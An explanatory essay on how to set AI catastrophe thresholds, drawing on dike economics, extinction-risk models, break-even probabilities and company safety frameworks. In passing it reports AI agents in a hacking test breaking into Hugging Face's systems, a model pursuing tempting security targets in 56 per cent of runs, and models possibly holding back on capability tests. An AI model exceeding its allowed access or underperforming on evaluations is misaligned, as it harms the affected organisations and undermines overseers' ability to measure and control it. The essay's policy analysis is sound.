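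Van Dantzig found it hard to put a value on human lives. He considered using what the state already paid to save lives, for example by guarding railway crossings, but these sums varied greatly. The 1953 flood caused material losses of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders, and doubling that figure to account for the deaths would value each one at about a million guilders. (His paper says 100,000, which does not match its own totals.) He thought even 100,000 guilders was far too high as a norm for all cases, but any sum that seemed acceptable would barely change the dike height.

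The height changes so little because each extra metre makes a flood about 13 times less likely. Doubling V adds only 27 centimetres to the best height, and multiplying it by ten adds 89 centimetres. An engineer can therefore build a good dike with only a rough idea of what a life is worth. Van Dantzig could estimate how the chance of a flood falls with height because the Dutch had usable records of high tides going back to 1888. AI developers have no comparable curve showing how much each extra dollar spent on safeguards reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

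In 2006 the economist Eijgenraam, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, called van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong". Van Dantzig assumed that the land would grow more valuable, but that each repair would return the flood probability to the same level. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009) explains that the best policy in a growing economy keeps the expected yearly loss within fixed bounds, so the flood probability must fall as the land becomes more valuable. For the same reason, a probability limit for AI would have to tighten if hospitals, banks and power grids came to depend more on systems that an attack could disable.

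### How much extinction risk AI's benefits could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) does a similar calculation for AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. He starts from the value that Americans place on a year of life, which is about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

Suppose that each year of using the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Using it for another year is worthwhile if the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk:

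(value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption) × 1 per cent < 10 per cent

The ratio in brackets is now 6, so society should use the AI. As people get richer, the ratio rises, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy it matters more. Society should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches 10.

How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, written as γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling. With γ at 1, Jones finds that society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57 per cent higher and a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

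If the yearly chance of extinction were 2 per cent instead of 1, society should never start using AI, whichever value of γ is right. Jones says he made up both probabilities. Weighing benefits therefore still requires an estimate of the probability, since an error of one percentage point could change the best policy from 40 years of use to none.

Jones's second model avoids this problem by solving for the probability. Society faces a single extinction risk when it adopts the AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk that the benefits would justify. Above this break-even probability, the precaution of not adopting the AI is worth the lost benefits. The table gives his results for an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year and for one that immediately makes consumption infinite. In the "longer lives" cases, the AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100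 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2 and Jones's discount rate, the future without AI is worth about 325 times a person's present yearly consumption, and a future with 10 per cent growth about 342 times. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/342, or about 5 per cent. Even infinite consumption would raise the value only to 350, because of the ceiling on wellbeing. If AI also halved the death rate, the value would rise to about 458 and the acceptable risk to 29 per cent. Longer lives have such a large effect because extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does.

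Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones tried a lower discount rate for the case of infinite consumption with γ at 2. Without longer lives, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. With longer lives, it rose from 30 to 91 per cent, because future generations would also live longer.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) later weighed the same benefits in *The Economics of p(doom)* and reached very different conclusions. They considered what a planner acting for humanity should do about AI that could replace all human labour and take over major decisions. With realistic risk aversion, the planner might choose not to develop the AI at all unless the risk of extinction could fall to zero. This result changes only if the benefits of extra consumption have no upper limit, and even then the planner would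 pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that AI far more capable than humans could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching the AI carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

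(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be one in three. These figures compare launching the AI immediately with never launching it. When Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the AI safer, a delay is often better, though usually for less than ten years. Discounting future years of life generally makes the best delay longer.

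At the other extreme, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that the benefits would justify only a negligible extinction risk, such as 0.001 per cent a century, because people can still get AI's benefits later if they develop it slowly, whereas extinction is permanent. Jones also notes that it may be best to wait for as long as waiting reduces the risk, and that his calculations apply to whatever risk remains. Bostrom would reply that about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. These disagreements are mostly about whose lives count, what a longer life is worth and how much safer a delay would make AI, so better estimates of the probability of extinction would not resolve most of them.

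The case for spending money on safety depends less on these choices. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the figure of about $10 million that American agencies spend to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of dying is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Jones assumes that the risk is 1 per cent over the next decade, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's output would achieve half of that reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade.

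Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. If the risk in his main case were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the best level of spending would also be zero. A government can use these results to argue for a larger safety budget while its experts disagree about the risk, but it still needs to know whether the risk is closer to 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

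### Objections to weighing risks against benefits

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that adding up gains and losses ignores who bears them. A factory's customers may gain more than its neighbours lose from pollution, but this does not give the neighbours a reason to accept the pollution. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving may qualify, since most people who face danger from other drivers also benefit from roads. Releasing the hacking model might not, because a hospital patient could die in an attack without gaining anything from the model.

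Even if AI benefited everyone equally, the same risk would be worth taking for some people but not for others. Suppose that AI would give every survivor 20 more years of life. By Bostrom's formula, someone with 8 years left would gain life expectancy at any extinction risk below 71 per cent, while someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25 per cent. A launch with a 50 per cent risk would therefore raise the older person's life expectancy and lower the younger one's. Jones finds a similar split by income, because poor people gain more from extra consumption and so have more reason to gamble on growth. Haggstrom, who is 58, complains in *Full speed ahead* that the head of Anthropic has more influence than almost anyone on whether Haggstrom himself lives to 65.

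Regulators can respond by capping the risk to each person as well as weighing the total. For radiation, ICRP asks operators to keep doses as low as is reasonable given the costs, and also restricts the dose or risk to any one person, because the cheapest way to reduce total harm might leave a few people badly exposed. But such a cap does little against attacks that could strike anyone in a country. Hansson's own rule also requires comparing risks with benefits, but separately for each person. His objection is therefore a reason to weigh benefits differently, and does not support a limit that ignores them.

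The economist Martin Weitzman raised a mathematical objection in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The expected loss can be infinite if the probability of a loss falls too slowly as its size increases. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI incident that costs more than $1 billion is 1 in 100, and a loss ten times as large is always one-tenth as likely. Incidents costing between $1 billion and $10 billion then add about $23 million a year to expected harm. Incidents costing between $10 billion and $100 billion add another $23 million, as does each further tenfold range. If losses have no upper limit, the expected harm is infinite. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed.

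Weitzman's result is about wellbeing rather than money. With few data, analysts cannot rule out extreme warming, and economists usually assume that the loss of wellbeing grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together these make the expected loss unbounded, so by cost-benefit analysis, it would be worth giving up almost anything today to avoid even a tiny chance of disaster.

One reply is that losses are finite, because people cannot lose more than everything they have. Van Dantzig drew a curve of flood losses that levels off where national life becomes impossible, and Jones likewise treats extinction as a finite loss. William Nordhaus, another economist, argued that Weitzman's result holds only under limited conditions. A ceiling on losses makes the expected loss finite, but Weitzman answered that the result may then depend on where the analyst puts the ceiling. Suppose that,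 in the example above, a loss ten times as large were one-fifth as likely instead of one-tenth. Each tenfold step would then add twice as much expected harm as the one before, and more than half of the total would come from the largest step below the ceiling. Nobody has data on incidents of that size, so an analyst's calculation of the net benefit of a release would mostly reflect a guess about the worst possible case.

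Economists disagree about how to value the loss from extinction. Jones's 2025 estimate counts only the lives of people alive today. When he adds a future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of output. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. Longtermist philosophers give great weight to the many people who might live in the distant future. If future wellbeing counts fully and AI does not lengthen lives, Jones's model allows no extinction risk, even in return for infinite consumption.

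In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments should not base catastrophe policy on the longtermist view, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They say ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more to prevent catastrophes. A government could use that analysis to choose its safety budget without putting a price on extinction. The analysis is less helpful for deciding what risk of extinction to allow, since a government that counted only present lives could set a limit as high as Bostrom's.

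Most incidents that would count as catastrophic under state law fall far short of human extinction, and regulators can already put a dollar value on the smaller ones. At $10 million a life, 50 deaths amount to $500 million, half the property damage California's definition requires. A regulator can therefore weigh such an incident against AI's benefits with the methods agencies use for road safety.

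### Who should do the weighing

Van Dantzig left the final choice to the government. Scientists could estimate sea levels and building costs, but he thought the authorities had to decide how much to multiply V to allow for deaths and disruption. He also admitted that he could not completely separate the two jobs. Choosing a best estimate for an uncertain constant is somewhat arbitrary, so the scientists who choose it make part of the decision. Jones's choice of γ also makes part of the decision, since raising γ from about 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable extinction risk from 35 to 5 per cent.

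Companies know the most about their own models, but they have a poor claim to decide how much risk other people should bear. A developer receives much of the income from a release, while most of the people an attack would harm neither own the company nor buy from it. The developer also cannot lose more than it is worth, so in a large enough disaster most of the losses fall on others. Even an honest company that weighed only its own gains and losses would therefore accept more risk than the public should.

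The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed shared this concern. Of the 98 statements they rated, the least supported was that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). Letting companies do so for now and governments later scored −1.03. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44).

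A regulator has a better claim to do the weighing because it acts under a law that elected representatives passed and can change. It can count harm to people who never bought the product, and courts can review its decisions. Still, the same experts mildly opposed letting governments set thresholds alone (−0.42) and were neutral about governments and companies setting them together (−0.03). They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Some warned that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

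The survey is weak evidence about what the wider public would consider legitimate. The researchers invited 379 people, mostly from an OECD network of AI policy experts, and fewer than half took part. The researchers also did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea. Respondents' strong opposition to companies deciding alone is still notable, because about a fifth of those who gave their occupation worked in the private sector.

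A specialist regulator may also have too narrow a remit. ICRP says that deciding whether an activity is justified goes far beyond radiation protection, since radiation may be only a small part of the activity's costs and benefits. An AI safety agency would face the same difficulty with a model that could help both drug researchers and people trying to build biological weapons. It might be able to estimate how much the model helps the weapon builders, but it would have no special knowledge of what faster drug research is worth. A legislature could set the overall balance and leave the agency to estimate the risks, although some of the weighing would still happen in the estimates, as van Dantzig found. A national legislature also wouldn't represent everyone at risk, since a model released in California could lead to an epidemic that kills people in other countries.

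California's SB 53 largely leaves companies to weigh the risks to the public against the benefits of a release. The law lets them choose their own capability thresholds and does not specify how to balance the two.

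## The case for thresholds without probability estimates

The capability thresholds that companies choose under laws such as California's rarely come with a probability of catastrophe. Some people defend this by arguing that a rough bound on the probability is enough to act on, and others by arguing that decisions should be based on the worst case. A threshold may also need little justification if it only triggers further review. And if a model cannot do the harmful thing at all, there is no probability to estimate.

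### Break-even probabilities

Suppose that an accident with probability p would cause a loss L, and that a precaution costing C would remove a share e of that loss. The precaution saves p × e × L on average, so it is worth its cost if

p > C / (eL)

The break-even probability is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent if the accident happened. For a precaution that costs $50 million and would halve a $10 billion loss, it is 50 million / (0.5 × 10 billion), or 1 per cent. A regulator who is confident that the accident is more likely than that can require the precaution without knowing whether the chance is 2 per cent or 20. Circular A-4, the White House's 2003 guide to regulatory analysis, recommends calculations of this kind when agencies cannot quantify an important benefit. The Department of Homeland Security has used them for rules against terrorism.

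The hacking model from the previous section shows that a regulator can choose a policy even when risk estimates vary widely. Limiting the model to vetted security firms cost $30 million a year in lost benefits and removed nine-tenths of the chance of a $100 billion attack. That is worthwhile if the annual chance of an attack under public release is above 30 million / (0.9 × 100 billion), or about 1 in 3,000. Withholding the model from the vetted firms as well would cost another $120 million a year. That is worthwhile only if the annual chance of an attack under vetted release is above 1.2 in 1,000, which corresponds to 12 in 1,000 under public release. Vetted release would therefore be the best option even if experts' estimates of the annual risk from public release ranged from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100.

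The other numbers in the formula matter as much as p. If the $50 million precaution also delayed $500 million of benefits, its break-even probability would rise from 1 to 11 per cent. Without the delay, but with the precaution removing a twentieth of the loss instead of half, the break-even probability would be 10 per cent. Developers usually know the cost of a precaution, C, much better than the share of the loss it would remove, e.

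For the largest losses, almost any precaution passes the break-even test. At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, eight billion deaths are a loss of $80 quadrillion. A $50 million precaution that halved the chance of that loss would be worth its cost at any probability above about 1 in 800 million. The IAEA's advisers doubted that analysts could credibly claim accident probabilities much below 1 in a million a year, so nobody could show that the precaution was wasteful. A regulator with many such precautions would have to compare how much each one reduces the risk, but the break-even formula takes that reduction as an input.

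### Planning for the worst case

Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For the hacking model, the worst outcome of any release is a $100 billion attack, and the worst outcome of no release is that defenders go without the model. Maximin therefore favours no release, even if the chance of an attack is one in a billion. The rule is hard to follow in general because everyday actions such as crossing a road can also end in death.

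The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, defends the rule for a narrower set of cases in *Maximin* (2020). He thinks it makes most sense when regulators cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes and one option has a catastrophic worst case that the others lack. Avoiding that worst case must also not cost too much or create a comparable danger.

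AI meets some of these conditions better than others. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin for any numerical threshold, so the first condition roughly holds. It holds less well for cybercrime, where analysts have estimates, though the range is wide. A pandemic or human extinction is clearly catastrophic, and the dispute is mostly about what would be lost by avoiding it. Bostrom would include the lives of people who die waiting for better medicine. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Both pausing and continuing could then end in catastrophe, and maximin would not clearly favour either.

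Anthropic's argument is about a company that stops alone, so it has less force against a rule that binds every developer, which is what advocates of red lines have mostly asked for. More than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, such as control nuclear weapons or copy itself without human oversight. Sunstein's conditions fit the nuclear example well, because a country loses little by keeping people in charge of its warheads. They fit a ban on models with strong hacking skills much less well, because the ban would also take those models away from people who repair software.

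Kasirzadeh suggests a milder form of precaution for the most capable systems, until researchers have better ways to test them. Developers would carry the burden of proving that a system is safe. They would place systems in a stricter class even when the estimated risk was below the usual threshold for it, test them for longer, and widen access in stages. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends wide safety margins and "good, not perfect" thresholds. But someone still has to decide how unlikely a catastrophe must be before a developer has met the burden of proof.

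Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build, test and restrict their models. He is right that people can change the risk, but probabilities can still be useful. Van Dantzig's flood probability also depended on human choices, so he estimated it for each height of dike.

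### Thresholds that only trigger scrutiny

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, proposed capability triggers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model gains a certain ability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model until they are ready. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to prevent customers from using it for that purpose and thieves from copying it. Karnofsky thought that people who disagree about how soon such dangers will arrive could still agree on the commitment, because it requires little until a model has the ability.

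The break-even formula shows why a trigger for further checks is easier to justify than a ban. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra tests cost $2 million and have a 50% chance of preventing a $10 billion loss. The tests are worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 1 in 2,500. A ban that removes the whole risk but gives up $1 billion of benefits is worthwhile only if the probability is above 1 in 10, which is 250 times as high. Regulators use compute thresholds to trigger further checks, so a developer whose model turns out to be harmless loses only the cost of those checks.

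This defence weakens when nobody knows how to build the required safeguard. Karnofsky's trigger then delays the model indefinitely, so supporters of the trigger would need the same evidence they would need to justify a ban. Supporters of a review that officials can end by refusing permission would need that evidence too.

### Models that cannot do the harmful thing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "inability argument" for the claim that a model is too weak to cause the harm. The paper distinguishes this from arguments that safeguards would contain a dangerous model or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used an inability argument by allowing the company to release a model with its ordinary protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently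 far away" from the thresholds.

Testing is the weak point. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique of five company policies by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, points out that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that is able to do a task may still fail it because the testers prompted it badly or because it held back. Kasirzadeh adds that people can improve a model after release by connecting it to other software, or combine several models that are each harmless alone.

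A clean test result therefore leaves some probability of danger. Suppose that a developer sees a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that its tests would reveal the ability 95 per cent of the time. If the tests find nothing, the remaining chance is

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2 per cent.

If the tests would reveal the ability only half the time, the remaining chance that the model has it is 11 per cent. The inability argument is safe for a model that fails even easy versions of the task, because a test is unlikely to miss so large a gap. The argument gets weaker as models approach the threshold, which is when a developer most needs to know how close its model is.

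### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes. Anthropic lists its thresholds by danger. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and revised them in September 2025. The table gives examples, with OpenAI's wording taken from its *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's from the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026.

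| Threshold | What meets it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical level for cybersecurity | The model finds unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from start to finish when given only a broad goal |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe |
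| Anthropic, AI research | Models could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly caused |
| Google DeepMind, first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

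None of these thresholds states a probability, but several depend on one. Google DeepMind's refers to expected harm, which includes a probability. Anthropic's weapons threshold describes an ability, but Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model has it make a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and another possibility "somewhat unlikely". One reader could take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000.

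A threshold can also imply a probability judgement by specifying whom the model must help. Suppose a country has 100 experts who could make a biological weapon and 100,000 people with basic training who could do so only with a model's help. If one person in a million would try in a given year, the experts account for one attempt in 10,000 years, and the model adds one attempt every ten years. On these numbers, it makes sense to set the threshold at help for novices. Someone who thought trained experts were far more likely than novices to attack would worry more about a model that made experts deadlier, and Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel weapons.

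Raman and colleagues similarly conclude that company tests can build in a tolerance for risk without stating it. Stelling and colleagues scored the published policies of 12 companies, and all of them scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. When a policy states no tolerance, the company sets one through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders have difficulty judging whether that tolerance is too high. The scores are based on what companies promise in their policies, so a company could be more careful in practice than its score suggests.

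Collman and colleagues want companies to publish probabilities even when these are guesses, and to revise them as they learn. Raman and colleagues are more cautious, because estimates for new kinds of catastrophe rest on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range. Publishing a broad range would at least show which decisions the disagreement affects.

Applying maximin requires a judgement about likelihood, because someone has to decide which worst cases are too far-fetched to consider. The inability argument needs no estimate of how many people will attempt an attack, but it does need confidence in the tests. Defenders of these thresholds are therefore right that a precise estimate is often unnecessary, but the thresholds almost always depend on some rough judgement of likelihood.

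### Whether capability tracks harm

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial that provides the best direct evidence on whether AI models help novices in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use the AI models of the time, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

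So few participants succeeded that the trial cannot rule out a real effect in either direction. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, runs from about 9 percentage points in the internet group's favour to 6 points in the AI group's. A 6-point gain would mean that AI nearly doubled the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group.

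During the same months, OpenAI was treating its newest models as dangerous in biology. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2025 the company described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High level. In July it released ChatGPT Agent, a model that can operate a computer for its user, with the safeguards for that level. The company said it was acting as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

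The trial doesn't show that this precaution was a mistake. Filters on biology questions do little harm compared with a pandemic, so even a small chance of real help to an attacker could justify them. The trial does count against treating a model's knowledge as a measure of its danger. Models of that period answered difficult written questions about laboratory work, yet novices who used them finished the full sequence no more often than novices who didn't. The trial would be a serious objection if OpenAI had used the same evidence to withhold the model altogether. It tested only models from mid-2025, and the result could differ for more capable ones.

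A model below the highest capability threshold can still do damage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in involved a model without OpenAI's highest rating, Critical, which GPT-6 Astra was the first to receive. OpenAI later built a test from the hardest tasks in the original one and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, which has the lower High rating, went after those targets in 56 per cent of runs with its usual safeguards off, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test itself, and it covers only one kind of temptation, but in that setting the more capable model was less inclined to misuse its abilities. A capability threshold cannot measure that difference.

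An AI system's capability limits how much harm it can cause, but a developer who knows only the capability has little basis for estimating the risk.

### What happened when models reached the thresholds

OpenAI's Critical threshold affected the company's work before anyone was sure that Astra had met it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. It tightened security, extended its monitoring of Astra, and paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet the new requirements. "Cannot rule out" was a sensible standard of evidence for a threshold that triggers scrutiny, because waiting for proof would have left the model under weaker controls.

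OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training, while its largest planned run stayed on hold. The company cited both the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons, so the decision cannot be attributed to the threshold alone. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. This is a measurable cost, the C in the break-even formula, but the company did not publish the probability or the expected reduction in harm needed to weigh against it.

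On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later, 27 days after the first warning. The company initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, in effect setting an exposure threshold. In a set of tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. This is a clear improvement, but converting it into a probability of catastrophe would require knowing how many attackers would try, how often they would try again after a refusal and what they could do if they succeeded.

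OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, required the company to stop developing a model that still scored Critical after safeguards. The 2025 version allows work to continue if the safeguards are strong enough. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was changing the framework again (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A company may have good reasons to revise a rule it wrote before such models existed. But the framework has never stated a tolerable level of risk, so outsiders cannot tell whether a new version accepts more risk or only describes the safeguards better.

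In February 2026, Anthropic changed what its thresholds commit it to. Under the original policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, but it has promised to follow them in some cases where it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

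Anthropic's reason is that pausing would be dangerous if less careful companies continued, though it concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. This argument also requires estimates. A pause could raise or lower the total risk, depending on how much Anthropic's models add to it, how far competitors would pull ahead and how much worse their safeguards are. The policy gives no figures for these. Anthropic also admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, so in the new version it asks for a strong argument instead of a fixed list of safeguards.

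In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had reached its threshold for AI research. It told investors early that month that it might "imminently" do so, and on November 10 it filed an amendment saying that it had, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (both filings quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A day before the amendment, in its safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company judged with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling in the pace of progress as well as an observed one, so the decision rests on a forecast. A few days earlier, outside researchers at METR had reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating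 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Later that month the company slowed down anyway. It postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. These decisions show that a company can hold back without a binding threshold, but they give less assurance about the future because Anthropic chose the delay and can choose when to end it.

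Both companies now want rules that apply to everyone. Amodei proposes that regulators should be able to block training or release when they find the risk unacceptable, as Mathur reports. To use that power, officials would have to say what level of risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's leaders propose shared limits on capability that a developer may pass only after proving that its safeguards are adequate, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the gains that models make by reasoning in steps. A perplexity score could help a regulator decide which models to examine first, but it would be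 a poor reason to forbid one, because two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do and who can use them.

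## Using rough risk estimates to place capability thresholds

Developers can test a model's capabilities far more reliably than they can estimate the harm it will cause. But a capability threshold that nobody has compared with an estimate of harm may be much too strict or much too lax. Koessler and colleagues propose that a company define a risk threshold, use it to set its capability thresholds, and then make most decisions about particular models by testing their capabilities.

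### From a risk limit to a capability test

A risk model connects the two thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will let its AI hacking model add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack. Its analysts expect criminals to make 200 attempts a year with the model's help, and they estimate how much each of three levels of ability would raise an attempt's chance of success. Multiplying each estimate by 200 gives roughly the added chance per year at that level.

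| What the model can do | Added chance of success per attempt | Added chance of an attack per year |
|---|---|---|
| Explain known attacks | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| Carry out single steps under an expert's direction | 1 in a million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Run a whole attack alone | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100 |

The company would set its capability threshold at the third level. Its testers would then only need to check whether a model can run a whole attack. The estimates can be rough, because the threshold would not change even if they were all four times too high or too low. If they were ten times too low, the second level would also exceed the limit.

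Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. This can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may not get access to the model and society may improve its defences. In the example, even a model that only explains known attacks could conceivably contribute to a disaster, so a company that considered only what was possible might restrict all three levels.

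The company must also decide which hazards and what time period its limit covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Likewise, an AI company that has separate limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons should make each one stricter than a limit that covers both. A limit on harm within 12 months could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

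Risk limits in other industries vary too widely to be much help in choosing the size of the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

### Arguments for and against the compromise

A company that sets a risk limit in advance cannot later declare whatever risk it estimates to be acceptable. Risk thresholds also let a company treat different dangers consistently, because it can measure them all in expected deaths or dollars. A regulator that sets a risk limit does not have to prescribe particular safeguards, which might soon be out of date.

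The main argument against risk thresholds is that the estimates are unreliable, because there are few past incidents to learn from and nobody fully understands why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. Another objection is that a general-purpose technology has more effects than any developer could foresee or be responsible for. Koessler and colleagues respond that regulators can apply the thresholds only to certain effects, such as single events that cause large-scale harm where no other company is involved between the developer and the harm.

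Risk thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. A company that wants to release a model can choose favourable assumptions, and outsiders will have trouble showing that those assumptions are wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to involve outside assessors. A company could also ask separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, so that none of them can easily see which answer would get the model released. This would not remove a bias that the assessors share. If five assessors each set their probability a fifth too low, the product of the five probabilities would be about two-thirds too low.

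Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, because the risk estimates are unreliable. A company that exceeded its risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It could even keep a capability threshold that was too lax by its own estimates, if the capability had large benefits or the company had good reasons to distrust the estimates.

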